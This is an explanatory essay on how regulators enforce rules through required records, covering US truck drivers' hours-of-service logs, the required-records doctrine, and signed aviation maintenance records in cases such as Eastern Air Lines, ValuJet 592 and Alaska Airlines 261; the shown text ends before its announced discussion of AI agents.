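# Enforcement through records in trucking, aviation and self-driving cars, and its use for AI agents

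## How rules are enforced through records

In record-based enforcement, regulators check that people follow a rule by inspecting records those people must keep, instead of watching what they do. US truck drivers have logged their hours for regulators since 1938. Aircraft mechanics sign for their repairs, and companies that test self-driving cars in California report on their tests. Legislators have also begun to write logging requirements that may apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In all of these fields, regulators see little of the conduct first-hand and get most of their information from documents that the regulated party produced.

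In 2020, the US hours-of-service rules allowed a truck driver to drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then required 10 hours off. To catch a breach directly, a police officer would have to follow one truck all day, and would learn about only one day of one driver's work. An auditor with six months of the same driver's logs can check roughly 130 working days, then move on to the next driver without leaving the office.

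Regulators rely on records partly because they cannot watch so many drivers on the road. The Congressional Research Service estimated in *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) that the rules cover 3.42 million drivers and 540,000 carriers, spread over the whole road network and working at all hours. Roadside stops are of limited help because officers have no test for fatigue like the one they have for alcohol. The rules therefore limit hours, which drivers can record, as a stand-in for fatigue.

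Records also suit an agency with few staff because the regulated party pays most of the cost of making them, and because investigators can consult them after a crash. A driver who doesn't know which week an auditor will check has some reason to follow the rules every week. But all of this depends on the record being true, and the person who writes it is often the one who would be fined for a violation it showed.

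### From the event to the penalty

A record has to get through six stages before it can cost a violator anything, and it can fail at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A driver drives, a mechanic replaces a part | The conduct that matters lies outside what the rule tells people to record |
| Capture | A person or device makes an entry | The entry is missing, late or false |
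| Storage | The company keeps the entry | Someone loses, alters or destroys it |
| Submission | The company gives it to the regulator | The company refuses, delays or hands over only the favourable part |
| Check | An inspector reads it and compares it with other evidence | Nobody reads it, or there is nothing to compare it with |
| Penalty | The regulator fines, suspends or prosecutes | The fine is smaller than the gain, or the law bars use of the record |

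The first of these failures is easy to overlook because everyone involved may be honest. In June 2014, a truck driver in New Jersey ran into the back of a stationary limousine bus, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. The driver had spent 12 hours driving a personal vehicle from Georgia to Delaware before going on duty, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a log of duty hours does not cover that trip.

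Strength at one stage does not make up for weakness at an earlier one. Locking a driver's log in a filing cabinet protects it from later changes, but any entries that were false when written stay false. An auditor who has only the log can see whether pages are missing and whether the hours add up. To find out whether the hours are true, the auditor has to cross-check the log against a record that the driver does not control, such as a toll receipt.

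People may try to defeat the system by falsifying, omitting or gaming records. Falsification means making, altering or deleting a record so that the account is untrue, as when a driver enters four hours of driving as sleep. Omission means failing to make or keep a required record. Deletion counts as falsification when the remaining records give a false account, as when a driver removes one bad day from a log that still looks complete. Throwing away the whole log is omission, because it leaves a gap that is obvious to the auditor.

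A company games its records when it improves its figures by choosing favorable definitions, conditions or thresholds, without making a false entry. For example, a company that must report every "significant" fault can define the word narrowly. If it must report faults per thousand miles, it can lower the rate by driving more miles in easy conditions. An inspector can punish false or missing entries, but if a gamed record is accurate, the regulator's main remedy is to rewrite the definition.

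### The duty to keep records in US law

Compulsory logs raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, and requiring people to record their own violations and hand over the records looks much like compelling testimony. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a case about wholesale fruit.

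During the Second World War, the Office of Price Administration capped prices and required dealers to keep records of their sales. In September 1944 it subpoenaed the records of Shapiro, a fruit and produce wholesaler, who handed them over while claiming the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors then charged him over tie-in sales, in which a seller makes customers take one product to get another. Shapiro argued that the agency had taken a purchaser's name and other leads from the invoices, and that the price-control statute gave immunity to anyone it compelled to produce such evidence.

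The Court rejected the defence. Building on *Wilson v. United States* (1911), it held that the privilege that protects private papers does not cover records the law validly requires people to keep so that the government can regulate the transactions concerned. Lawyers call this the required-records doctrine. Shapiro's invoices fell within it because an appropriate regulation required them, they were relevant to the agency's lawful purpose, and Shapiro could make the sales only under a licence. The opinion also answers the charge of compulsion with an argument from John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence. The duty to keep books came before any crime and applied to every transaction, so a dealer who ends up recording an illegal sale chose to commit that crime without being forced by the state.

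The reach of the doctrine was disputed from the start. The majority assumed that it had some limits, but found no serious doubt that it applied where the regulated activity was sufficiently connected to a public concern and the government could constitutionally both regulate the activity and require the records. The Fifth Amendment still protected spoken testimony. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that this reasoning would turn every record Congress may require individuals to keep into a public record, which the Fifth Amendment would no longer protect. He had a point about the breadth, since the majority itself listed some two dozen statutes with similar provisions, including two that covered trucks and aircraft, the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 and the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938.

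The history of the price-control bill explains why the majority cared so much. The House of Representatives had struck out the power to require records, and the agency's general counsel warned the Senate that by failing to keep records, or by destroying or falsifying them, "a person may violate the act with impunity and little fear of detection". Congress restored the power. It also restored licensing, which a Senate committee thought essential in trades with many sellers because officials could not otherwise establish who was subject to the rules. If Shapiro had won, an unincorporated dealer could have gained immunity by handing over the books, and enforcement would have failed at the penalty stage.

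The statute made it an offence to fail to keep the required records, and a separate offence to make an entry "false in any material respect", whether or not the underlying conduct was legal. A dealer who overcharged a customer and then recorded the legal price therefore committed a second offence by making the false entry.

### When a false record pays

An invented example shows what the second offence can and cannot do. Suppose that a driver who exceeds the hours limit on a trip earns an extra 400 dollars. The chance of an audit is 0.2, and an auditor who finds the violation imposes a fine of 5,000 dollars. The driver cares only about the average result, and obeying the rule yields zero. Violating the rule and recording it honestly then yields

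400 − (0.2 × 5,000) = −600 dollars.

A modest chance of an audit is enough to make the honest violator lose money. Now let the driver falsify the log, at a cost of 50 dollars in effort, and let the law add 10,000 dollars to the fine for a false record. Write q for the chance that an audit, once it takes place, sees through the falsification. The driver pays the combined 15,000 dollars only if there is an audit and the audit succeeds, so the expected result is

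400 − 50 − (0.2 × q × 15,000) = 350 − 3,000q dollars.

Cheating pays whenever q is below 350 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.117. Without the extra fine for the separate offence, the threshold would be 0.35. The extra fine therefore deters falsification even when auditors detect only one false log in eight.

Auditing deters falsification much less when audits detect almost no false records. If q, the chance that an audit detects a false record, is 0.01, the driver can expect to gain 320 dollars by falsifying. Auditing every trip instead of one in five would still leave an expected gain of 200 dollars. At the original audit rate, the regulator would need a combined penalty above 175,000 dollars to deter the driver through fines alone. A cross-check that raised q to 0.2 would turn the gain into an expected loss of 250 dollars with the same number of audits and the same fines. The quality of the check matters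 so much because more audits and bigger fines deter falsifiers only if audits can detect false records.

A driver who keeps no log can't be caught falsifying one, so missing logs also need their own penalty. If the chance of an audit is 20%, keeping no log is profitable whenever the fine for a missing log is below $2,000.

Nobody observes q directly in real enforcement, but data from the years of paper truck logs offer a hint. According to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service, inspectors issued out-of-service orders for hours violations to about 5% of the drivers they checked between 2004 and 2007, and to about 4% in 2008 and 2009. Such an order forbids a driver to continue until they have had enough rest. In a 2010 survey, 10% of drivers admitted breaking the rules regularly and another 27% sometimes; earlier surveys had produced totals of 40% to 75%, depending on how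 they defined a violation. The gap between the inspection and survey figures is not a detection rate, because an inspector judges one driver at one stop and issues an order only for a serious breach, while drivers in a survey report their habits. Still, one would expect such a gap if many false logs went undetected.

The arithmetic also leaves out much that drivers care about, including their safety scores, their chances of future work and their own honesty. Some drivers said their dispatchers' schedules forced them to break the rules, and fining the driver does little about that.

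### Paperwork and conduct

Checking whether a record is true takes more time and money than reading it, so an auditor under pressure to cover many firms may only check that the documents are in order. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999) argues that auditing spread because of political demands for accountability and control that exceed what audits can deliver. Power also argues that organisations formalise their work to make it auditable, and that audits bring in values of their own, often with damaging effects on the organisations being audited. On this view, an audit can come to test paperwork instead of conduct. A trucking firm might pass because every log is present, signed and correctly added up, even though its drivers are exhausted.

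It is less clear how often this happens. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three criticisms of the original argument: that it centred on the United Kingdom, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and that it had no theory of the mechanism behind the effects it described. The second criticism is the most serious for anyone designing an enforcement system, because cases chosen for already showing the effect can't be used to work out how often audits go wrong. Power has since answered the critics with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes organisations. The original book is still more useful as a description of one way audits fail than as a reason to expect failure in any particular case.

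Other scholars see more promise in checking a firm's internal processes. Management-based regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in an influential 2003 article, requires firms to assess the risks their business creates and write a plan for managing them. As *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains, the regulator then penalises firms that write no plan or do not follow the one they wrote.

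Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that food and chemical plants differ too much for uniform rules to address each plant's risks, and that the people who run a plant know more about it than the regulator does. So each firm identifies its own hazards, adopts procedures against them and documents what it changes, and outside auditors may review the result. Coglianese and Crum want the same approach for AI, whose products and uses vary even more and change quickly.

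Coglianese and Crum cite some evidence that requiring firms to plan for risks works. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators made food companies adopt hazard plans. The food result is stronger evidence, because a plant can't reduce illness just by what it writes in its files. They add that good results are never guaranteed, and that regulators must still decide which firms to cover, what to require of them and how closely people inside the firm must oversee the work.

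A management plan is also more open to Power's objection than a driver's log, because it describes what a firm intends to do rather than what it did. To punish a firm for departing from its own plan, a regulator still has to establish what the firm did, and it usually does so from logs, signatures and test results written by people at the firm.

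## Paper logbooks in trucking, 1938 to 2011

For most of the twentieth century, the main evidence of a US truck driver's working hours was a paper log the driver filled in by hand. Congress authorised limits on drivers' hours in 1935, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated trucking, adopted the first ones a few years later. Long-haul trucks at the time averaged only 25 miles per hour, and the best daily run was about 250 miles, according to *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2000) by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which has enforced the limits since 2000.

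### The limits and the problem of fatigue

The basic limits changed little between 1962 and January 2004, when FMCSA brought in new ones.

| | 1962 to 2003 | From January 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving between long rests | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| Long rest | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Working day | No driving after 15 hours on duty, not counting breaks | No driving more than 14 hours after starting work, counting breaks |
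| Working week | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | The same, but 34 hours off in a row reset the count |

Under the old rules a driver could drive for 10 hours, rest for 8 and drive for another 6, for a total of 16 hours of driving in one day. The new rules cut that to 14. But they allowed more driving over a week, because the reset raised the maximum from 60 hours in seven days to 77, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) pointed out in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2005). IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, opposed the reset.

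Because there is no test for fatigue, officials struggle to establish it even after a crash. Police officers at the scene deal first with the injured and the traffic. The Congressional Research Service notes that crash investigators hesitate to list fatigue as a factor because they may have to defend the finding in court. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, once spent a year investigating 182 crashes that had killed the truck driver. It cited fatigue for 57 of the drivers (31%), more often than any other cause. Investigators usually have to infer fatigue from indirect evidence, such as the time of day and the hours a driver had worked and slept. Some of that evidence comes from the log, so a false log can hide the cause of a crash as well as a breach of the rules.

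### One false day

A paper log covers one day on a grid, with the 24 hours across the top and a row for each of four duty statuses: off duty, in the sleeper berth (a bed in the cab), driving, and on duty but not driving, which includes fuelling and waiting at a loading dock. The driver draws a line along the row for the current status, moves to another row when the status changes, and notes where each change happened. Drivers had to keep copies for seven days, and carriers, the firms they drove for, had to keep the logs for six months, according to Wood's appeals court opinion in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2011).

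A hypothetical day under the 2004 rules shows how little a driver had to change. The driver travels at a steady 55 miles per hour without stopping.

| Time | What the driver did | What the driver entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 am to 9 am | Waited and loaded at a warehouse | Sleeper berth |
| 9 am to 8 pm | Drove | Driving |
| 8 pm to 9 pm | Drove | Off duty |
| After 9 pm | Rested | Off duty |

The driver covered 660 miles in 12 hours, one hour over the driving limit, and was still driving 16 hours after starting work. On paper, the working day began at 9 am and the same trip took 11 hours, at a believable average of 60 miles per hour. The false entries also help on later days. The driver can leave at 6 am the next morning, after ten hours of rest on paper but only nine in fact, and 11 hours count toward the weekly limit instead of 16.

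Suppose an inspector stops this truck at 7:30 pm. The log shows ten and a half hours of driving, so the driver appears to have half an hour left, although the legal working day ended at 7 pm. The inspector can check that the hours add up and that the truck could have reached its location in the driving time logged. The inspector will learn of the four hours at the warehouse only if a paper in the cab has a time on it or the driver admits to them.

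The weekly limit was also hard to check at the roadside. In January 2005 IIHS interviewed one inspector in each of 12 states. Some explained that drivers had to show logs for only the past week. If a driver had taken 34 hours off in the middle of that week, those logs did not show all the hours in the count before the break. Some inspectors thought the new rules had made the daily limit easier to verify, because breaks no longer stopped the clock.

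### Checking logs against other documents

An auditor at the carrier's office had more evidence to work with. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers; Supporting Documents* (2004) aimed to clarify that carriers already had a duty to verify their drivers' logs, including those of independent drivers working for them. Carriers also had to make sure that drivers handed in supporting documents, such as fuel receipts, toll records and delivery papers. Auditors used these to establish where a truck was at a given moment, then checked the same moment on the log's grid. With two documents, they could also work out whether the truck could have covered the distance in the time logged.

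In the invented case, the log shows the driver stopping at the destination for the night at 8 pm, but a toll record would place the truck about 27 miles short of it at 8:30 pm. A warehouse receipt that the driver signed at 7 am would contradict the sleeper-berth entry. If the route had no tolls and the warehouse didn't record times, the log would probably pass.

Two NTSB investigations found false entries in drivers' logs by comparing them with other records. Both date from after 2011, when most carriers could still use paper. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2013) describes H & O Transport, a Kentucky carrier whose truck had run into a line of traffic in Tennessee, killing two people. Investigators checked 386 log pages from five drivers against fuel receipts and driving times, and found false entries on 134 (35%). In January 2014, a driver for DND International crashed into stationary emergency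 vehicles in Illinois. The NTSB checked the logs of four other DND drivers against toll data and found that 74 of 461 (16%) were false. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the driver in the crash had covered about 1,000 miles in 26 hours with at most five and a half hours of rest, and had falsified the logs to hide it.

These percentages are minimums for the logs examined, because a false entry was counted only if a document contradicted it. They are a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because the NTSB chose both firms after a crash. Most carriers never had their logs checked this way. FMCSA told Congress that its few hundred investigators could review only about 3% of active carriers a year.

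The worst case in the 2013 letter involved Highway Star, a Michigan carrier. On 2 March 2013 one of its trucks, travelling at 67 miles per hour, hit a car in slow traffic near Elizabethtown, Kentucky, killing six of the car's eight occupants. Police found log pages in the truck that showed the driver off duty from 18 to 25 February. The NTSB asked the carrier for its copies, and they matched. A further search of the truck uncovered a second set of pages, which listed trips from 21 February to the day of the crash with no day off. According to this second set, the driver had driven for 72.75 hours since 26 February.

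The carrier's copies matched the first set because both came from the same driver, so the match was no evidence that the log was true. Investigators also compared the logs of eight Highway Star drivers with records the drivers had not written (pay records, fuel receipts, roadside inspection reports and travel times) and found false entries for all eight. One of the other drivers also had two sets of logs. The NTSB concluded that the carrier routinely scheduled trips that drivers could not complete within the legal hours.

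FMCSA had reviewed Highway Star in the same week as the crash. It had opened the review because of the carrier's record of unsafe driving, and its investigators did not check drivers' hours, even though earlier reviews had found hours violations. The NTSB estimated that 63% of FMCSA's reviews in 2013 were similarly narrow, up from 38% in 2011. Less than three weeks after the crash, FMCSA ordered the carrier to stop operating. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) announced that the carrier had allowed or required its drivers to falsify their logs.

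### What drivers admitted

Crash investigations cannot show how common false logs were, so researchers asked drivers. The method was controversial. Heavy Duty Trucking summed up a round table on FMCSA's proposed rules in 2000 as "My data is better than your data". There, Elisa Braver of IIHS and two other safety advocates argued that interviews with drivers gave the truest picture of log cheating.

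For *Long hours and fatigue* (1992), one of the largest such surveys, Braver and colleagues interviewed 1,249 tractor-trailer drivers in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Oregon between December 1990 and April 1991. They approached drivers at inspection stations and truck stops, and 89% of those eligible took part. Almost three-quarters gave answers indicating that they broke the hours rules. About two-thirds said they routinely drove or worked more than the weekly maximum.

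Anne McCartt, Laurie Hellinga and Mark Solomon asked about logs more directly in surveys for IIHS in late 2003, just before the new limits took effect, and late 2004, almost a year after. They interviewed long-distance drivers at weigh stations in Pennsylvania and Oregon, 693 in the first survey and 706 in the second. When asked how often they omitted hours they had worked from their logbooks, 32% in 2003 and 33% in 2004 said "often" or "sometimes". About another fifth said they rarely did, and 48% said they never did. In both years, only a little over a third thought that most drivers' logs were generally accurate.

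The new rules therefore did little to reduce logbook falsification, at least in their first year. The share of drivers who said they never exceeded the weekly limit rose from 61% to 71%, but IIHS attributed this to the 34-hour reset, which had made some of the old violations legal.

These answers probably understate the cheating. A driver who admits to a false log is admitting to an offence, and some of the interviews for the 1992 survey took place at inspection stations. McCartt and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping the interviews anonymous, paying ten dollars and telling drivers they were not enforcement staff. More than 90% of the drivers approached agreed to talk, but most of those who refused were in a hurry to finish a trip, and they may be the most likely to break the rules.

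Errors in the other direction are possible too. Drivers who disliked the rules had a reason to call them unworkable, and a driver's opinion about "most drivers" may rest on little more than conversations at truck stops. IIHS had also taken a side in the debate, petitioning for mandatory electronic recorders since 1995.

The surveys also asked different questions in different places, so the fall from three-quarters to a third is not a trend. For the 2010 federal survey, in which 37% of drivers admitted to breaking the hours rules at least sometimes, interviewers spoke to 1,265 drivers at 32 truck stops, according to ISHN's *Survey of long haul truck drivers underscores safety concerns*. None of these surveys can give an exact rate of falsification, but a third of drivers probably would not admit to leaving out hours if false logs were rare.

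### Pay, schedules and waiting time

Most of these drivers earned more if they drove more miles. Carriers pay almost all US long-haul drivers by the mile, and more than half of them earn nothing for work other than driving, according to *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (2020). In the IIHS surveys, 65% of drivers in 2003 and 70% in 2004 earned by the mile. Most of the others received a percentage of the load's value, and very few earned an hourly wage.

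The invented driver's four hours at the warehouse earned nothing but used up four of the 14 hours in the working day. With an honest log, the driver would have had to stop at 7 pm, after 550 miles instead of 660. At an assumed 40 cents a mile, the driver would have earned 44 dollars less, and the load might have arrived a day late. The warehouse caused the delay, but the driver or the carrier would be fined for the false log.

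In both IIHS surveys, about half of the drivers typically waited more than an hour to pick up a load. More than a quarter said that dispatchers or shippers often or sometimes gave them unrealistic delivery times, and more than half often found the legal parking places full when they wanted to sleep. Braver and colleagues named tight schedules and low pay rates as a main reason for violations.

Drivers have an interest in blaming the people who set their schedules, so it is useful that the evidence in the Highway Star investigation came from the carrier's records as well as from drivers' complaints. It is less certain how much a change in pay would help. The NTSB (1995) asked the Federal Highway Administration, then in charge of truck safety, to examine whether the way drivers were paid affected violations and fatigue. *Safe rates and unpaid labor* argues that drivers who are paid for waiting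 and loading can reach their target income in fewer hours, and so have less reason to break the limits.

### The 2010 recorder rule

A recorder connected to the engine logs driving time automatically, so the driver doesn't have to enter it. In the 2004 IIHS survey, 38% of drivers already had an electronic recorder or other on-board computer, but 94% of those drivers also kept a paper log.

FMCSA proposed compulsory recorders for long-haul and regional trucks in 2000, but dropped the idea in 2003 because it lacked good data on costs and benefits. In April 2010 it adopted a narrower rule (FMCSA, 2010). If a single review of a carrier found a violation rate of 10% or more for any of the listed hours rules, the carrier had to fit recorders in all its trucks and use them for two years. Carriers had until June 2012 to comply.

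An earlier draft had required two such reviews within two years. Carriers that met that test had a crash rate 90% above that of carriers in general, compared with 40% for those that met the final, stricter rule. FMCSA accepted the weaker link with crashes to reach more carriers. Even so, the rule would have covered only an estimated 5,700 carriers, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Silent on Plans for EOBR Rule; Agency Could Restart Process Entirely*, or about 1% of the 532,000 that FMCSA (2014) later counted. The rule also depended on the audits it was meant to improve on, because a carrier whose false logs got past the auditor would stay below 10% and keep using paper logs.

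The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and three drivers challenged the rule, and in August 2011 the federal appeals court in Chicago struck it down. A 1988 statute required any rule on monitoring devices in trucks to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators", but allowed carriers to use them to monitor productivity. FMCSA had written one sentence saying it had taken its statutory duties into account.

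Wood, writing for the court, held that the agency had to explain what distinguishes monitoring productivity from harassment, and what would prevent carriers from harassing drivers. A recorder can send a driver's hours to the carrier as they accumulate, so a dispatcher could use the same data as an inspector to see that a tired driver still had legal hours left. Drivers had told the agency that carriers used this information to press them to keep driving when they were tired.

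The court did not find that recorders led to harassment, and suggested that FMCSA could study this by comparing carriers with and without them. It also did not decide whether compulsory recorders violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But it vacated the whole rule, including the technical standards for the devices, and most carriers could keep using paper logs until FMCSA's 2015 device mandate took effect.

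## Signed maintenance records in aviation, to 2010

An auditor can compare a truck driver's log with toll records and fuel receipts, but aircraft maintenance leaves few such outside records. To see whether a mechanic greased a mechanism inside the tail, an inspector would have to reopen the panel. Reopening finished work takes time and risks damaging or misassembling a part. Some tasks leave no visible trace, so a skipped test of a working flight data recorder looks the same as a completed one. Airlines and regulators therefore rely on the signature of a person who did the work or took responsibility for it.

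### What a signature certifies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, requires every maintenance record entry to describe the work and give the date it was completed (Code of Federal Regulations, section 43.9, *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*). If the work is satisfactory, the person approving it signs the entry and adds the number and kind of their certificate. If someone else did the work, the entry must also name that person. The signed approval is the maintenance release, which returns the aircraft to service. It covers only the work described, so a mechanic who signs for a new tyre is not approving the engine.

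Airlines have their own version of this rule. Under section 121.709 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an airline could not fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised mechanic or repairman had signed a release or log entry. The signer certified that:

- the work followed the airline's manual;
- an authorised person had inspected every item that required inspection and found the work satisfactory;
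- no known condition made the aircraft unairworthy;
- the aircraft was safe to operate, as far as this work was concerned.

The airline could specify in its manual that a mechanic's signature stood for all of these statements, instead of printing them on the form.

The person who signs for maintenance work may have seen little of it. Under section 121.378, a person in charge of maintenance must hold a certificate but "need not physically observe and direct each worker constantly". Airlines must list the tasks that could endanger a flight if done badly, and a second person must inspect that work. For other tasks, the mechanic's signature may be the only check.

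Section 121.380, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance recording requirements* (2010), governed how long airlines kept their records.

| Record | How long the airline kept it |
|---|---|
| Proof that the work met the conditions for release | Until someone repeated or superseded the work, or for one year |
| Last complete overhaul of the airframe, an engine or another major unit | Until another overhaul of the same scope |
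| Current status, including flying hours, parts with a fixed life and compliance with FAA safety orders | Until sale, when the records passed to the buyer |

Other aircraft owners keep records for similar periods under section 91.417 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Maintenance records*. Both sections give the FAA and the NTSB access to the records. After a year, an investigator may find a status entry showing that an airline complied with a safety order, but not the detailed paperwork behind it.

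For decades, section 43.12 banned any "fraudulent or intentionally false entry" in a required maintenance record. In November 2025, the FAA replaced it with section 3.403, which covers most of aviation and also forbids knowingly omitting a material fact. Offenders can lose their certificates or pay a civil penalty. ARSA (2024), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, explains that a statement is intentionally false if it concerns a material fact and the person making it actually knows it is untrue. To prove fraud, the FAA must also show that the person intended to deceive and that someone acted on the statement.

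An honest mistake is not falsification under this test. FAA had proposed to prohibit incorrect statements too, but airlines, pilots and repair firms objected that this would punish honest errors and discourage people from reporting safety problems. FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) explains that the agency settled for the power to withdraw an approval if an incorrect statement was material to that approval. Bans on false entries do little when nobody makes an entry, as happened before a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024. They also do little when a mechanic fits a part without knowing that its certificate is forged.

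### Eastern Air Lines

In July 1990 a federal grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Eastern Air Lines and several of its managers for conspiring to falsify maintenance records. According to the indictment, managers at airports in New York and Atlanta had repairs and scheduled maintenance recorded as complete when nobody had done the work. They were under pressure to keep aircraft flying, and an accurate entry could have led to a delayed or cancelled flight.

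The machinists' union had complained about Eastern's maintenance for years, but Eastern dismissed the complaints as a bargaining tactic in their bitter labour dispute. FAA inspectors had also found many violations, which Eastern agreed to settle for $9.5 million in 1987. Only a criminal investigation led to charges over the false entries. Eastern stopped flying in January 1991, and later pleaded guilty and accepted a fine of $3.5 million.

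Truck drivers usually earned more by falsifying their logs. Eastern gained from the extra flights, but a mechanic there who signed for work that hadn't been done gained little beyond a manager's approval and risked losing their certificate.

### ValuJet 592

On 11 May 1996 ValuJet flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in old oxygen generators carried in the forward hold. These steel cylinders supply oxygen to the drop-down masks in a cabin. Pulling on a mask releases a spring-loaded hammer, which sets off a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and typically heats the cylinder to 450–500°F (about 230–260°C).

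The generators came from two MD-80 airliners that ValuJet had bought and sent to SabreTech, a repair company in Miami. Most were past their 12-year life, so ValuJet told SabreTech to replace them all. ValuJet's work card listed the steps, and mechanics had to sign by each one. Step 2 was to cap the firing pin of any generator that was not yet used up. SabreTech had no caps in stock. Its mechanics removed about 144 generators, of which some 138 could still fire, and capped none of them.

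According to the NTSB, 72 people had logged about 910 hours on the job, but only two mechanics signed the cards, one for each aircraft. One had removed only about ten generators and had installed none of the new ones. The other knew that the old generators needed caps but had not checked whether anyone had fitted them. An inspector who signed the final inspection for one aircraft also knew about the caps, but accepted an assurance that the parts department would take care of them.

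SabreTech was under time pressure. Its contract let ValuJet claim 2,500 dollars for each day an aircraft was late. One of the mechanics described working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. The other recalled a lead mechanic's instruction to "go out there and sell this job", and took it to mean signing the cards and getting an inspector to sign them too.

Both mechanics said that when they signed, they were thinking about whether the MD-80s were airworthy, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the aircraft were not. The new generators were in place. The false entry concerned the old ones, which mechanics had put in cardboard boxes. A clerk repacked the boxes, a colleague prepared a shipping ticket that described the contents as empty, and ValuJet loaded them onto the older DC-9 operating flight 592. The NTSB found that the DC-9 was properly maintained. An auditor who checked its records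 before take-off would have had no reason to ground it, because the false entries were in the records of two other aircraft.

Investigators pieced this together after the crash from interviews, SabreTech's paperwork and six leftover generators found in its building. The NTSB concluded that caps would probably not have kept the generators off the flight, but would very likely have stopped them from firing. It also criticised the work card for not requiring an inspector's signature, since an inspector might have noticed the missing caps. Judging by this case, requiring a signature is a weak remedy, because an inspector who knew about the caps still signed a related card.

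The NTSB had already asked the FAA to look for false entries by analysing selected records in detail and visiting work sites unannounced. It did so after investigating a 1995 accident in which a Tower Air jumbo jet ran off a runway in New York. The airline's records listed a flight data recorder test that nobody had carried out. The FAA replied in February 1997 that it already used both methods and considered them adequate. The NTSB disagreed, pointing out that false entries were still going undetected.

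### The prosecution of SabreTech

Prosecutors charged SabreTech and three employees with conspiracy to falsify maintenance records, and brought further counts over particular entries. The jury acquitted the company of all these charges. One employee had fled, and CBS News reported that the jury also acquitted the other two, a vice president of maintenance and a mechanic.

Juries do not give reasons, but the false-statement counts required proof that the defendants acted knowingly and wilfully. That is harder to prove when dozens of people share a job and one of them signs for it, because the signature identifies someone to question but does not by itself prove what that person knew.

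The jury convicted SabreTech of eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous material and one of failing to train its staff. The judge fined the company 2 million dollars and ordered it to pay about 9 million in restitution. In October 2001 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court threw out the eight recklessness counts in *United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc* (2001). Judge Dubina wrote that SabreTech's staff "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". Congress had made it a crime to recklessly break hazardous-material rules issued under the aviation statute, but the government had issued the rules in this case under a different statute, which punished only wilful violations.

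The training conviction survived because several employees testified that they had received no training, and the jury could infer from SabreTech's manual on handling hazardous material that the company knew the rules. In August 2002 a judge resentenced SabreTech to a $500,000 fine and three years' probation, the maximum under federal guidelines according to the Transportation Department inspector general's notice *SabreTech Fined $500,000 in ValuJet Crash Resentencing* (2002). SabreTech also settled state murder charges by pleading no contest to a hazardous-material charge, and its parent company donated another $500,000, CBS News reported. No jury convicted anyone of falsifying the work cards.

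### Departures from the manual

Mechanics also skip or change steps when they see no danger in it. In *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations* (2000), McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues studied four maintenance organisations through documents, interviews and staff surveys. They asked technicians whether they had followed the official procedure for a task they had just done, and 34% said they had not, most often because they knew a better or quicker way.

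Four organisations are too few to give a rate for the whole industry. Like the truck drivers in earlier surveys, the technicians may have under-reported their breaches. Hobbs and Williamson (2000) also found that procedural shortcuts were among the most frequent unsafe acts in a larger Australian survey, which drew 1,359 replies from aircraft engineers and other maintenance staff. Only about 29% of recipients returned that survey, and they may have had more to report than the rest.

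These departures matter for signatures because a US airline's release certifies that the work followed the manual. A mechanic who uses a better method and then signs has made an untrue statement, even though the work is sound. Suppose mechanics depart from the manual on 34% of tasks, independently of one another, and one release covers three tasks. The chance that all three followed the manual is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29%, so about 71% of such releases would be untrue in some respect. For ten tasks the figure would be 98%. Real departures are unlikely to be independent, since a mechanic who takes one shortcut may take others. Still, an inspector who treated every departure as falsification would soon cite almost everyone and would learn little about which departures were dangerous.

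### Alaska Airlines 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that holds the nose at the right angle. A long screw turning in a nut moves the stabiliser up and down. Salvage crews recovered the screw from the seabed with remnants of the nut's thread wrapped around it. Most of the thread had worn away and the rest had sheared off. Investigators found no effective grease on the part of the screw that ran through the nut.

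According to the records, mechanics had maintained the assembly on schedule. In September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland, a mechanic measured the play between the screw and the nut at 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted limit, and the paperwork called for a new nut. Another shift repeated the measurement several times, got 0.033 inches, and released the aircraft with the old nut. In September 1999, a mechanic in San Francisco signed for greasing the assembly. He or she later told investigators that the job took about an hour, but the manufacturer estimated four.

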